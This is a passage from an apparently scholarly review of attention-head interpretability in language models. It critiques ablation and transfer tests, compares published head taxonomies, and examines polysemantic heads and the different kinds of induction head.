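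On the greater-than task in OLMoE, the two measures even rank the two groups of heads differently. Removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy more than removing the task heads (6.0 points compared with 4.6), but lowered the logit difference less (2.21 compared with 2.33). One of the three results behind the mixture-of-experts hypothesis therefore depends on the choice of measure.

### Heads whose removal raised accuracy by 37 points

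Pythia was poor at variable binding, with 49.0% accuracy. The five heads Xu selected gave 30% to 40% of their attention to the right city and 20% to 34% to the wrong one. Removing all five raised accuracy to 86.4%, and removing any one raised it by 13 to 23 points.

Four of the five heads attend mainly to the first token, and Xu suggests that the output of these attention sinks had been competing with the real computation. Xu also excluded first-token heads and selected five of the remaining heads. Removing this second group lowered accuracy by 16.2 points, and Xu describes it as the circuit that supports the task. But head 7.2 is in both groups, and removing it alone improved accuracy by at least 13 points, which is unexpected for part of a supporting circuit.

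Excluding first-token heads helped find useful heads in one model but did not work in the others. In OLMo, all five heads selected without the exclusion attend mainly to the first token, yet removing them lowered performance by 26.6 points. Three of them helped the task, one (12.9) hurt it and one made almost no difference. Removing the five heads selected after the exclusion had almost no effect.

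For this reason Xu recommends ablating every head in a group individually, which is good advice but does not replace the group test. Xu states that a group's effect is roughly the sum of its heads' effects, but the accuracy gains from ablating five Pythia heads separately add up to at least 65 points, even though accuracy could rise by at most 51.

A head that interferes with one task may help with another. Head 8.5 is one of the five interferers, but it ranked first among Pythia's greater-than heads, and removing those heads lowered performance by 69 points. Heads 8.7 and 12.1 are also interferers, and both belong to the S-inhibition group that supports IOI. The interferer category therefore describes a head's effect on one task in one model. Xu acknowledges that this is the only clear case of interference in the study.

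### Necessity, decodability, repair and transfer

A head can matter to a task without doing what its label says. Quirke separates four kinds of evidence for a role, which form a ladder of increasingly strong claims:

1. **Necessity:** removing the head damages the task.
2. **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read task information from the head's output.
3. **Same-prompt repair:** after ablation, restoring the head's original output at chosen positions repairs the damage.
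4. **Cross-prompt transfer:** copying the head's output into a prompt that requires a different operation makes the model perform the original operation.

The experiments tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control. Quirke looked for heads whose removal lowered the log-probability of the right answer on one kind of question much more than on any other. The top five heads were clearly selective in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and question type, including the control.

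Clock times in Qwen gave one of the strongest cases. Removing the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, making it about 6.5 times less probable. The largest drop on any other kind of question was 0.486. For the leading head, 0.0, restoring its output at the prompt positions repaired most of the damage, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 6%.

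Quirke then copied the head's output from a question like "What time is it 3 hours after 2:00?" into one with "before". The answer to the addition question became more likely, but by less than in the control, where both questions required the same operation. Wrong answers and wrongly formatted answers became more likely too. Head 0.0 is in the first layer and receives only the token embeddings as input, so its output may mostly encode which words and numbers are in the prompt.

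The table compares this head with others that passed the repair test but also failed to transfer an operation:

| Model and questions | Head | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in log-probability of the source answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, number properties | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
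| Llama, comparisons | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

The middle two steps of the ladder are easier to pass than they sound. Randomly chosen heads from the same layers distinguished the kinds of question at least as well as the selected heads did, so decodability hardly separates heads with a role from those without one. Repair is partly guaranteed because restoring a head's own output at every position undoes the ablation. The repair test does show whether the head matters while the model processes the question or while it produces the answer.

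Head 23.12 in Qwen shows why the timing is useful. It had the largest selective effect on arithmetic. Restoring it at the answer positions repaired all the damage, while restoring it at the prompt positions repaired 2%, so it seems to support the answer rather than recognise the operation. It is also not specific to arithmetic, since removing it spoiled 9.2% of the model's written answers to arithmetic questions and as many as 10% on another kind of question.

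### Whether the transfer test can detect a success

A failed transfer is informative only if the method would have detected a successful one. Quirke ran two positive controls.

One experiment averaged activations over worked examples to get a function vector, a direction that represents a task. Adding this vector to Qwen's residual stream raised the success rate on comparisons from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task unclear. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, the success rate stayed at zero. The method can therefore supply a missing instruction, but this control does not show that it can override an existing one.

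The other control used a two-layer model trained on addition and subtraction modulo 10. In one of three training runs, the model stored the operation in a compact form in the residual stream. Changing that representation raised the rate of switched answers from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest random control. In the other two runs, the model formed no strong representation of this kind, so those runs provided no test of the method.

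Quirke does not conclude that attention heads lack portable instructions, because neither control involved the heads' output. The full transfer test covered only about half the combinations of model and question type, and it used 25 questions of each type, with fixed wording. It did not cover MLPs or larger combinations of components, and the results for heads lack complete confidence intervals.

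A later experiment on Qwen used expressions such as (a + b) × c and tried to switch the plus to a minus by adding a direction to the residual stream. None of 32 answers switched in either direction, which puts the true switching rate below 10.9% with 95% confidence. One of the two directions barely affected the output, so its result is weaker evidence.

### Whether a role label should have to pass

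How to test a label depends on what it claims. "Previous-token head" describes where a head attends, and copying the head's output into another prompt would not test that. "Addition head" suggests that the model uses the head's output to select which operation to perform. If copying that output into another prompt fails to transfer the operation, the failure counts against this interpretation, particularly when a control has just as large an effect.

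But a head could carry part of an instruction and still fail the transfer test, because the target question still contains the word "before" and every other head can still attend to it. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* describes a similar problem in Llama-3.2-3B. A classifier could identify the task perfectly from the activations at single positions, but replacing the activations at one position never transferred the task, in any of the 28 layers. The paper concludes that the model distributes information about the task. Quirke often replaced outputs across much of the prompt, but in only one to five heads.

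Transfer between prompts can work for attention heads. In the IOI experiments described earlier, Wang and colleagues made GPT-2 small favour the wrong name by replacing its S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from sentences in which the first two names had swapped places. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions did not have this effect. The swap overrode information that was still in the prompt, and the control showed that the effect depended on the names' positions rather than on which names were used. This experiment would be a good positive control for the transfer test, since it involves heads rather than the residual stream.

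The comparison also suggests a fairer test. Wang and colleagues patched all four heads together and designed sentences that changed one signal at a time. A transfer test of a single head is reasonable for the claim that the head alone selects an operation, but to test the weaker claim that it contributes to the selection, the researcher should transfer the whole group.

### Heads that resemble human brain signals

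A recognisable attention profile can recur across many models without marking the heads that a task depends on. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads with electrical brain activity (EEG) from people completing patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. For each pair of the eight patterns, they measured how much the average brain signals differed and how much a head's outputs differed. A head's brain score is the rank correlation between these two sets of 28 differences.

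Across 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, heads' brain scores were almost unrelated to their estimated effect on the answer, with an average rank correlation of 0.017. But many of the 20 heads with the highest brain scores in Llama-3.1-70B were either "repetition" heads, which attend to repeated symbols, or "novelty" heads, which attend to a symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. Heads with novelty-like attention profiles also appeared in separate analyses of all 17 models, and they tended to attend where people looked.

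Pinier and colleagues removed increasing numbers of heads in different orders and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss, in points | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Largest estimated effect on the answer | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Highest brain score | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Closest to the repetition profile | 11.2 | 15.5% |
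| Closest to the novelty profile | 0.3 or less | Any |

Removing novelty heads usually did less damage than removing random ones. In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, removing 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing as many random heads typically brought it below 50%. In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that appears once is also the correct answer, so many heads attend to the answer even though the model does not depend on them.

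On average, the novelty template matched 46.7% of all heads, about the same as the 44.4% among the 20 heads with the highest brain scores. A template that fits nearly half of a model's heads is unlikely to identify a specialised role.

The random heads did not come from the same layers as the heads they were compared with, which may have affected the results. In a smaller test in the appendix, Pinier and colleagues removed 130 repetition heads from Llama-3.1-70B, then 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers. This time, removing the novelty heads reduced performance more, by 15 points compared with 5.5 for the repetition heads. Novelty heads as a whole may therefore look unimportant partly because many are in layers that matter less for this task.

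Yet removing 25 heads with neither profile, from similar layers, lowered performance by 3.8 points on average. The drop per head was larger than for heads with either profile, but this is only a rough guide because the effects of removing individual heads do not simply add up. Removing 130 heads with neither profile from the same layers would be a fairer comparison.

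## How published head taxonomies were built

Researchers need a list of possible labels before they can test whether a label fits a head. The published lists differ in the property used to sort heads, the criteria for placing a head in a class, whether a head can belong to two classes, and how many heads are left unclassified. Two researchers can therefore give the same head different names even if they agree on every measurement.

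### Attention targets and grammar

The earliest taxonomies sorted heads by the kind of word they attend to. According to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), Raganato and Tiedemann described heads in 2018 that attend to the current token, its neighbours or the end of the sentence. Two groups added grammatical categories a year later.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models, in particular the encoder, the half that reads the source sentence. Each encoder had 48 heads. They ranked the heads by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score of the predicted word back through the network and divides the credit among its components. They then examined attention patterns, mostly those of the top-ranked heads, and defined three classes:

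- **Positional:** the head's strongest attention falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time, in practice the previous or next token.
- **Syntactic:** the strongest attention finds a word in a given grammatical relation, such as a verb's object, at least 10% more often than a baseline that always picks the most common relative position.
- **Rare words:** the head attends to the least frequent words in the sentence.

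The rare-words class has one head in each model, always in the first layer. In models trained on subtitles, this head pointed to the rarest word in 66% of sentences, not counting sentences made up entirely of very common words.

Pande and colleagues later replaced the first two rules, which are mismatched, with a single test. The second rule is also ambiguous, because the improvement it requires could be relative or in percentage points. In one English–Russian model, the best head for linking an adverb to its verb was right 52% of the time, compared with 46% for the baseline. That is an improvement of 6 percentage points, or 13% in relative terms, and the head qualifies for this relation only if the rule means relative improvement. Voita and colleagues scored each relation separately, so a head can qualify for several.

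To test whether the unlabelled heads mattered, they gave every head a gate and trained the model to close as many gates as it could. With 10 of its 48 heads left, one model lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard score for overlap with human translations. Another model, cut to 17 heads, still had heads from every class. Most of the unlabelled heads therefore seem to have been dispensable. However, the encoder's other weights were still being trained while the gates closed, so the heads that were kept may have learned to do what the removed heads had done. Causal Head Gating, the source of the facilitating, interfering and irrelevant labels, avoids this by training only the gates. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites that method as evidence that a head's effect can depend on context.

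Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, used each of BERT's 144 heads to predict grammatical relations between words. For any word, a head's prediction was the other word that received the most attention. They checked the predictions against newspaper text annotated for grammar and compared the best head for each relation with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. They set no threshold for counting a head as grammatical. The head numbers below are the paper's own.

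| Relation | Best head | Head's accuracy | Fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the" and its noun) | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary ("was" in "was seen") | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Adjective and its noun | 4-10 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |

Ranking first on a task is a weak criterion for classifying a head, because some head always ranks first. Head 4-10 is the best of 144 at linking nouns to the nouns they modify, but a rule that ignores grammar does just as well. The results for determiners and direct objects are much more convincing. Nine heads had the best results on all 14 relations listed, with 4-10 best at four of them. No head was good at grammar in general. The best overall found the right word 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word.

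Head 8-10 also shows that a head's label depends on how it is examined. In this head, direct objects attend to their verbs, but words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP], BERT's separator token. Someone surveying average attention could easily classify it as a separator head. Clark and colleagues suggest that attending to the separator serves as a no-op when a head's function does not apply, much like the attention sinks in later models.

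### One circuit, or four stages of thought

The IOI circuit's taxonomy groups heads by their role in a single computation. The path-patching search described earlier produced seven classes, which cover 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Each of these heads belongs to only one class. The other 118 heads (82%) are unclassified because the search covered only one task.

In their survey, Zheng and colleagues tried to combine names from many such studies into one system. They drew on cognitive neuroscience and divided problem-solving into four stages.

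| Stage | What its heads do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge recalling | Bring in what the model learned in training | Memory heads, which retrieve facts about something in the prompt; negative heads, which favour "no" in yes-or-no questions |
| In-context identification | Find structure, grammar and meaning in the prompt | Previous-token, duplicate-token and name mover heads |
| Latent reasoning | Combine the information and draw conclusions | Induction heads; inhibition heads; successor heads, which produce the next item in a series |
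| Expression preparation | Turn the result into output | Amplification heads, which boost the right letter in multiple-choice questions; coherence heads, which keep the answer in the user's language |

Zheng and colleagues collected head types that earlier papers had named and assigned each to a stage based on the description of its function. The evidence for the types is therefore as uneven as in the original papers, some of which studied only toy models. The survey sorts names rather than the heads of any particular model, so the question of unlabelled heads does not arise. Most types fall in the two middle stages, and the survey's tables list only four for the first stage and five for the last.

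Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the stages overlap. They place subject heads and relation heads, which pick out the attributes of a subject or a relation, under in-context identification. But in their walkthrough of the IOI task, they put the same two types under knowledge recalling.

That walkthrough also fits the original circuit poorly. It places name movers in the second stage and inhibition heads in the third, but in GPT-2 small the S-inhibition heads act before the name movers. The survey accounts for this by allowing models to return to earlier stages, but then we can infer little from a head's stage about when it acts. The walkthrough ends with an amplification head raising Mary's logit, but the IOI study found no such class of heads, and its name movers raise that logit themselves. The four stages are useful for organizing the literature, but assigning a head to one adds no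 evidence about what the head does.

### Cognitive functions found by a probe

Ma, Wang and colleagues (*Cognitive Mirrors*, 2025) also start from human cognition, but they measure which heads are associated with each function. Four of the eight functions they chose are basic: retrieval from the prompt, knowledge recall, semantic understanding and syntactic understanding. The other four are mathematical calculation, logical reasoning, inference and decision-making.

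Their dataset, CogQA, began with 750 questions from five reasoning benchmarks. GPT-4o split each one into smaller steps and assigned one function to every step. Three annotators discarded incoherent breakdowns and corrected the functions, leaving 570 questions and 3,402 subquestions. The procedure for finding heads is as follows:

1. The model under study answers each subquestion, with the earlier steps and their answers in the prompt.
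2. Another language model picks the five most important tokens in the answer. Each head's output is averaged over these tokens and joined to the average output of its layer.
3. A small neural network, the probe, learns to predict the subquestion's function from all the heads' outputs.
4. Each head receives an importance score for each function.

The score multiplies the head's input to the probe by the gradient of the probe's prediction:

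importance of head j for function c = average over subquestions of (∂ŷ_c/∂x_j · x_j)

where x_j is the head's input and ŷ_c is the probe's logit for function c. The score therefore measures how the probe uses a head, and the language model may use it differently. The probe could, for example, recognise calculation steps by the digits in their answers. Quirke's finding that randomly chosen heads reveal the kind of question as well as selected ones is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

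The number of heads in a class depends on the cut-off. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 6.45% of the 1,024 heads score above 0.01 for retrieval and 3.42% (about 35 heads) for inference, the smallest share of any function. But when Ma and colleagues instead set the cut-off at the elbow of each function's ranked scores, they count 139 inference heads, more than twice the 59 for calculation. A claim that a function is "sparse" therefore needs to include the cut-off rule used.

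To test the classes, they multiplied the selected heads' outputs by about 0.001, which nearly removes them, and did the same to an equal number of random heads. They then measured the share of answers that stayed similar to the model's original answers, whether or not the original answers were correct, and called this share accuracy. The table shows it for cases where they suppressed the heads for one function and tested a different function.

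| Model | Heads suppressed | Retrieval answers preserved | Recall answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Retrieval | 8.2% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recall | 75.3% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38.2% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 71.2% | 30.3% |

The Qwen results support both labels. In Llama, suppressing the retrieval heads changed slightly more recall answers than suppressing the recall heads did, so the "retrieval" label may be too narrow there. But suppressing the recall heads damaged recall more on a second measure, a learned similarity score called COMET.

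Across six models and eight functions, removing the selected heads usually did more damage than removing random ones, but not always. In Llama-3.2-3B, 80.1% of calculation answers remained correct after the calculation heads were removed, compared with 69.7% after random heads were removed. Some test sets were also small. The decision-making percentages are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests that there were only 22 questions of that type. Ma and colleagues do not mention taking the random heads from the same layers as the selected heads, although retrieval heads cluster in the middle layers and calculation heads are more common in higher ones.

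Another test measured accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems. Suppressing the calculation heads cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 82% to 38% and Qwen3-8B's from 94% to 34%, but the results don't include a comparison with suppressing random heads on these problems. Pushing the same heads in the direction associated with correct answers raised Llama's score by only two problems and left Qwen's unchanged.

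Ma and colleagues do not settle whether classes may overlap. Every head has eight scores and can pass the cut-off for several functions, which they present as an advantage of their method. But they also list the assumption that each head has one function as a limitation.

### The tokens that ablation hurts most

A head can also take its class from the text on which the model misses it most. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, did this for a two-layer attention-only model with 16 heads. (These are not the Wang and colleagues of the IOI study.) They replaced one head's output with its mean and, across 100,000 text samples, found the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. They then checked each token against four patterns, in this order:

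1. **Induction:** the token continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.
2. **Dyck patterns:** the token closes a bracket, a quotation or a pair such as "neither … nor".
3. **Skip n-grams:** the token completes a set phrase with a gap, such as "prevent … from".
4. **N-grams:** the token completes an unbroken phrase.

Each token counts toward the first pattern it matches. The order matters because the n-gram check is very broad. It accepts any sequence, from the most-attended token to the predicted one, that occurs for at least two of the head's tokens. If this check had come first, many tokens that matched other patterns would probably have been classified as n-grams.

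Each head is assigned to the class that explains the most of its tokens, even if that is less than half. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues give the example of a head with 30% Dyck patterns (matching brackets), 10% skip n-grams, 20% n-grams and 40% unexplained. It counts as a Dyck head, although 70% of its tokens do not fit the label and a single unidentified pattern could explain more tokens than the Dyck patterns do.

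Real heads varied just as much. Of the three Dyck heads in this small model, the automatic check explained 98% of the tokens for head 1.5, 43.2% for 1.3 and only 23.4% for 0.7. Reading the remaining tokens by hand showed that the check had missed many bracket-like cases for 0.7, such as capitalised text between runs of spaces. The label for 0.7 may well be right, but it rests largely on that manual reading. The single label for 1.3 leaves out a substantial second role, skip n-grams (32.6%).

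Wang, Hoogland and colleagues label all 16 heads. They identified two previous-token heads, one current-token head and two induction heads, mainly by their attention. The other 11, including the Dyck heads, are "multigram" heads, which help to predict common phrases. Because this class is so broad, labelling every head was easier than it sounds. The labels also describe only the most extreme cases, since 1,000 tokens were taken from 100,000 samples, or one for every hundred samples.

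A head's class can depend on when in training it is examined. Head 0.7 helped to complete words such as "transactions" partway through training and only later switched to brackets. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues tracked the complexity of each head's weights throughout training with a measure called the local learning coefficient, then clustered the resulting curves. The clusters matched the head types, which gives the classes some support because the clustering used no information about attention or about which tokens each head affected.

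### The schemes compared

The table compares the six schemes. MAPS, which sorts heads by the word pairs in their weights, would be another scheme with overlapping categories.

| Scheme | Sorts on | How a head enters a class | More than one class? | Heads without a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation encoders | Attention target | Passes a 90% rule or beats a baseline by 10% | Yes | No total given |
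| BERT grammar | Grammatical relation | Has the highest accuracy | Yes | 135 of 144 are not best at any listed relation |
| IOI circuit | Place in one task's circuit | Affects the answer along a given path, then passes further checks | No | 118 of 144 |
| Four stages | Resemblance to a stage of human thought | Has a name in an earlier paper | Yes, in practice | Does not apply |
| Cognitive functions | Information a probe uses | Scores above a cut-off | Yes by score, no by assumption | No total given |
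| Most-affected tokens | Patterns in text where ablation hurts | Explains more tokens than any other pattern | No | 0 of 16 |

The last column is a poor guide to quality. The IOI circuit leaves most heads unlabelled because its criteria for including a head are strict and its scope is narrow. The scheme that labels every head can do so because one of its classes is broad enough to include any head that doesn't fit the others.

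### Re-scoring the IOI labels

A change of procedure changes which heads are assigned to each class, even when the model and class names stay the same. Yamagiwa and colleagues needed labelled heads in GPT-2 small to evaluate the Projection Kernel, so they took the IOI labels from a figure in the original paper. Their list differs from the 26 heads given earlier because it has a third previous-token head, 2.9, and its backup heads include 11.3 but not 9.0.

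They then scored every head on 128 sequences, each made of 100 random tokens followed by a copy of those tokens. Head 0.5 had the highest duplicate-token score, 0.703, followed by head 3.0 with 0.660. They replaced head 0.10 with 0.5 because 0.10 was not in the top ten, where the lowest score was 0.023. Both choices are defensible, since 0.10 matters on IOI sentences while 0.5 is much better at finding repeated tokens in general.

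Yamagiwa and colleagues extended the IOI list of previous-token and induction heads. They took the top ten heads for each class and gave the matching label to any that did not already have an IOI name. Previous-token heads rose from three to ten and induction heads from four to six, even though the "fuzzy" induction heads 5.8 and 5.9 dropped out.

The figure of ten previous-token heads is simply the length of the list they chose to consider. Their published scores make it possible to count again with a fixed threshold:

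| Minimum score | Duplicate-token | Previous-token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | At least 10 | At least 10 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The top two duplicate-token heads form a clear group, and scores drop sharply after them. Scores in the other two classes decline gradually, and at a threshold of 0.5 there are no more previous-token heads than duplicate-token heads.

Existing labels also took priority over scores. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.1 have induction scores of 0.437, 0.458 and 0.474 but remained name movers or backups. Head 5.0 scored lower, at 0.425, but became an induction head because it had no earlier label. Head 0.1 is still listed as a duplicate-token head, even though it looks like an identity head on random tokens. Its average attention to its own position is 0.918, the second-highest in the model, and its duplicate-token score is only 0.133.

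### Four GPT-2 small heads in each scheme

The final table shows how the schemes classify four well-studied heads. The four-stage survey sorts class names into stages, so each head's stage follows from its IOI name. The last four rows are empty because those studies labelled heads in other models. Filling them in would require new experiments. For the two encoder schemes, it would also require deciding how to treat a model in which words cannot attend to later words.

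| Scheme | 0.10 | 5.5 | 8.10 | 9.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI circuit | Duplicate-token ("fuzzy") | Induction | S-inhibition | Name mover |
| IOI labels after re-scoring | No class | Induction | S-inhibition | Name mover |
| Four stages | In-context identification | Latent reasoning | Latent reasoning | In-context identification |
| Translation encoders | No label | No label | No label | No label |
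| BERT grammar | No label | No label | No label | No label |
| Cognitive functions | No label | No label | No label | No label |
| Most-affected tokens | No label | No label | No label | No label |

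## Heads with several functions and functions spread over several heads

A taxonomy that gives each head one label assumes that each head does one job and does it alone. Researchers have found heads that do several jobs, and some evidence that a single job can be spread over several heads. Heads with the same label can also behave differently, and two reasonable tests for the same role can identify different heads.

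### Several jobs in one head

Head 1.4 of a small four-layer attention-only model is one of the best-documented polysemantic heads, which do unrelated jobs in different contexts. Researchers noticed that it acted as a previous-token head in one part of a prompt and as an induction head in another. They then ran the model on 5,000 samples of web text and code and classified about 5 million rows of the head's attention pattern, one row for each query position. They labelled a row only if the behaviours on their list accounted for at least 95% of its attention.

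The head most often attended to the last few tokens, and in many other rows it was inactive. A large share of rows fitted no label. When the query was a new line with three or seven spaces of indentation, about 87% of rows were unclassified. The researchers believe that in most of these the head attended to an earlier line with a deeper indent, a rule missing from their list.

To test whether the model uses these behaviours, they wrote code-like prompts for three of them. At the position where the head should matter, they redirected all of its attention to the start token.

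| Behaviour | Prompts | Right answer ranked first, before and after | Average probability of right answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93%, 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
| Attending to a deeper indent | 50 | 100%, 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
| Attending to recent tokens | 50 | 100%, 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

Redirecting the head at other positions had little effect. Each set of prompts came from a single template designed to bring out the behaviour, and the experiments included no comparison with other heads. Still, the effects are large, and a researcher who used only one of the three templates would have had good evidence for a label that left out most of what the head does.

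Head 10.2 in GPT-2 small is a similar case in a larger model. Its autoencoder features suggested two unrelated functions, copying digits (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and completing web addresses. Kissane and colleagues zeroed each head in layer 10 on synthetic prompts for both tasks, and zeroing head 10.2 had a noticeably larger effect than zeroing the others on each task. Measuring the loss on ordinary text would show whether the head is simply important in general.

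*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner example from Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's production models. Earlier work had found an early-layer head that attends from one newline to the previous one and helps compute the width of a line. On general text, the same head also joins the pieces of split words and years. It attends from "ability" back to "interpret", and from "776" back to "1" in 1776.

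Two attention patterns that look different could still be the same operation in the head. Luger and colleagues therefore collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for its strongest token pairs and plotted them along the directions in which they varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. The researchers treat such plots as a source of hypotheses rather than a test, because a visible difference may not affect what the head does. Even a correctly identified behaviour can be hard to describe exactly. For example, the head strongly joins the pieces of a year only for years from 1000 to 1986.

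### How many heads have only one job

Whether a head has one function or several depends heavily on how finely a researcher divides behaviours. In the autoencoder survey of GPT-2 small, Krzyzanowski judged that 14 of the 144 heads had top ten features that were all closely related. Another eight heads had only one or two exceptions, and four had features in exactly two groups. Many of the other decisions were debatable. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 promoted words related to the text's topic. Krzyzanowski counted the head as polysemantic because some of the topics had nothing in common, but acknowledged that it could be a general "context" head.

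Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Oskin divided each head's attention among twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token, to tokens 2 to 8 back, to an induction target or to a content word at least 65 tokens back. Excluding attention to sinks, the median head gave only 23% of its attention to its top operation. By this measure, 1 head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse.

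Most of these twelve operations are ranges of distance, so a head that does one thing, such as averaging the last 16 tokens, can divide its attention among several categories. When Oskin merged the operations into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure local heads. The categories can also be too broad. The best operation for 490 heads was attending to distant content words, which could cover many different functions. MAPS, which used four broad categories of word relations, found that only a minority of labelled heads crossed categories.

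An average share of attention also cannot distinguish a head that mixes operations from one that switches between them. Suppose two heads each give 25% of their attention to induction targets. The first does so at every position, while the second gives them all of its attention at a quarter of positions and none elsewhere. Only the second clearly acts as an induction head in some contexts. Classifying rows one at a time, as the researchers did with head 1.4, separates these cases. Oskin concludes that every head runs several operations at once, but the averages support a weaker claim, that few heads attend only to one narrow range of positions on this kind of text. Oskin did not ablate any heads, so it is unknown how much of the mixture affects the model's predictions.

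### Several jobs or one broad job

Some heads that seem to do several things may have a single job that researchers first described too narrowly. Earlier work had identified a head in Haiku 3.5 that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the examples on which this head was most active. Plots of its queries, keys and outputs showed one continuous cloud, with no separate clusters.

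They then broke its attention scores down into pairs of features, one at the query and one at the key. The features differed between multiple-choice questions, sentiment labels and dialogue, but in each case the head matched "about to produce this content" at the query with "this is the relevant content" at the key, then copied the matched content. The key features for different contexts were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, yet the head's key weights mapped them close together. By contrast, the line-width head's weights placed its year features close only to other features about years.

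Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single function, which is to help the model repeat something from its context by identifying what the model is about to mention. They are not fully convinced, because they checked only a handful of examples and their description is too imprecise to test on every text.

The same ambiguity affects name mover 9.6. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the head's computation into singular directions and concludes that the head performs several independent computations. One direction separates names from action words such as "went" and "gave", another marks salient entities, and a third responds to the start of the sequence. But separating names from action words and picking out the salient name could both be steps in moving a name, so this is weaker evidence of polysemanticity than the line-width head provides.

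*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits the weights of the same head, 9.6, into components. In a sentence where the answer was "Mary", one component mainly lowered a feature for predicting male names and raised one for predicting female names. The paper reports no component specific to "Mary". A gender signal would help the model choose Mary over John, but not over Anna. Since 9.6 reliably copies the particular name it attends to, other components must carry the rest of the information.

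### Different jobs under the label "induction head"

Two heads can pass the standard induction test and still respond to different things. In GPT-2 small, head 5.1 responds mainly to long matches, while one matching token is enough for head 5.5. Their outputs also differ. As the match grows to two tokens or more, 5.1's direct contribution to the correct answer's logit rises steeply, while 5.5's stays roughly constant. GPT-2 medium shows signs of both kinds of head.

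These two types may lie on a continuum. Oskin compared each head's attention to induction targets with its average attention at the same distance. In Mistral-7B, 107 heads gave induction targets at least three times this average after a one-token match. For 101 of them, the preference was at least 1.5 times stronger after longer matches. Head 18.0 gave induction targets 21 times its average attention after a one-token match and 176 times after a two-token match.

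Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, tested how induction heads behave when the context contains several earlier copies of the same text. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and examined induction heads in layer 15. In the paper's numbering, head 1 mostly attended to the latest copy, head 6 to the first, and head 4 to all of them about equally. Head 7 also attended to all of them, but included the words around the usual target.

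When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the words of the third copy, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. In another test, they mixed three scrambled versions of the phrase, each repeated three times, so that the same word had different successors in different versions. Most of the heads attended more to the successor from the matching version, and head 7 began to do so after the first three phrases. The study covers five heads and variations on one phrase, and it measures only attention, so it is unclear how common these attention patterns are or how much they affect predictions.

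The standard test does not detect most of these differences. It uses a block of random tokens followed by one copy, so nearly every position in the second half has a long match, and a head like 5.1 scores well even though it does not respond to short ones. Because there is only one earlier copy, a head that attends most to the first copy scores the same as one that attends most to the latest. Varying the match length and the number of copies would reveal both differences with little extra work.

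### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Researchers have proposed two kinds of head, induction heads and function-vector (FV) heads, to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The outputs of FV heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

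To score a head for function vectors, they average its output over prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in the prompt's examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and insert the average:

FV score = P(right answer, with the average inserted) − P(right answer, without it)

Yin and Steinhardt labelled the top 2% of heads on each of two scores. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and shared 5% to 15% of their heads in the other five. The lack of overlap is less striking because four of the models have fewer than 150 heads, so their top 2% is at most three heads, and a single shared head would be an overlap of at least a third.

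The two kinds of heads were still related. In most models, function vector (FV) heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on FV score. They form two nearly separate classes when only the top 2% of heads on each score are counted.

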